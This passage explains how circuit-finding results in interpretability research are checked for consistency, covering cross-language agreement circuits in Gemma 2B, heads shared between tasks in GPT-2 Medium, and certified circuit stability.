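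Comparing languages can also help distinguish between explanations. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found that the circuit for subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B was highly consistent between English and Spanish, and that a single direction representing whether the subject is singular or plural drove agreement in both. This favours an explanation based on grammatical number over one based on particular English word endings, but it doesn't exclude a rival circuit that also works in both languages.

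An explanation can also gain support from a different task. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 Medium in which the name task and a task about the colours of objects shared about 78 per cent of their most important heads. The tasks have little wording in common, so the overlap suggests that the heads perform general steps, such as detecting repetition and copying. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite work in which models that used more consistent circuits across variations of the input generalised better to longer inputs and new combinations. Circuit consistency may therefore help predict how a model behaves on untried prompts.

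*Certified Circuits* takes a more formal approach to stability and certifies that a circuit's structure will not change under limited changes to the dataset used to find it. That would make an explanation less dependent on which examples happened to be chosen. But a method can return the same circuit every time and still miss a different, equally good one, as the searches without an overlap penalty tended to do.

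Requiring the same circuit everywhere can also be too strict, because a model may use different mechanisms in different settings. For example, some of mGPT's signals for the name task were specific to one language, so a description of them that is correct in Spanish could fail in English.
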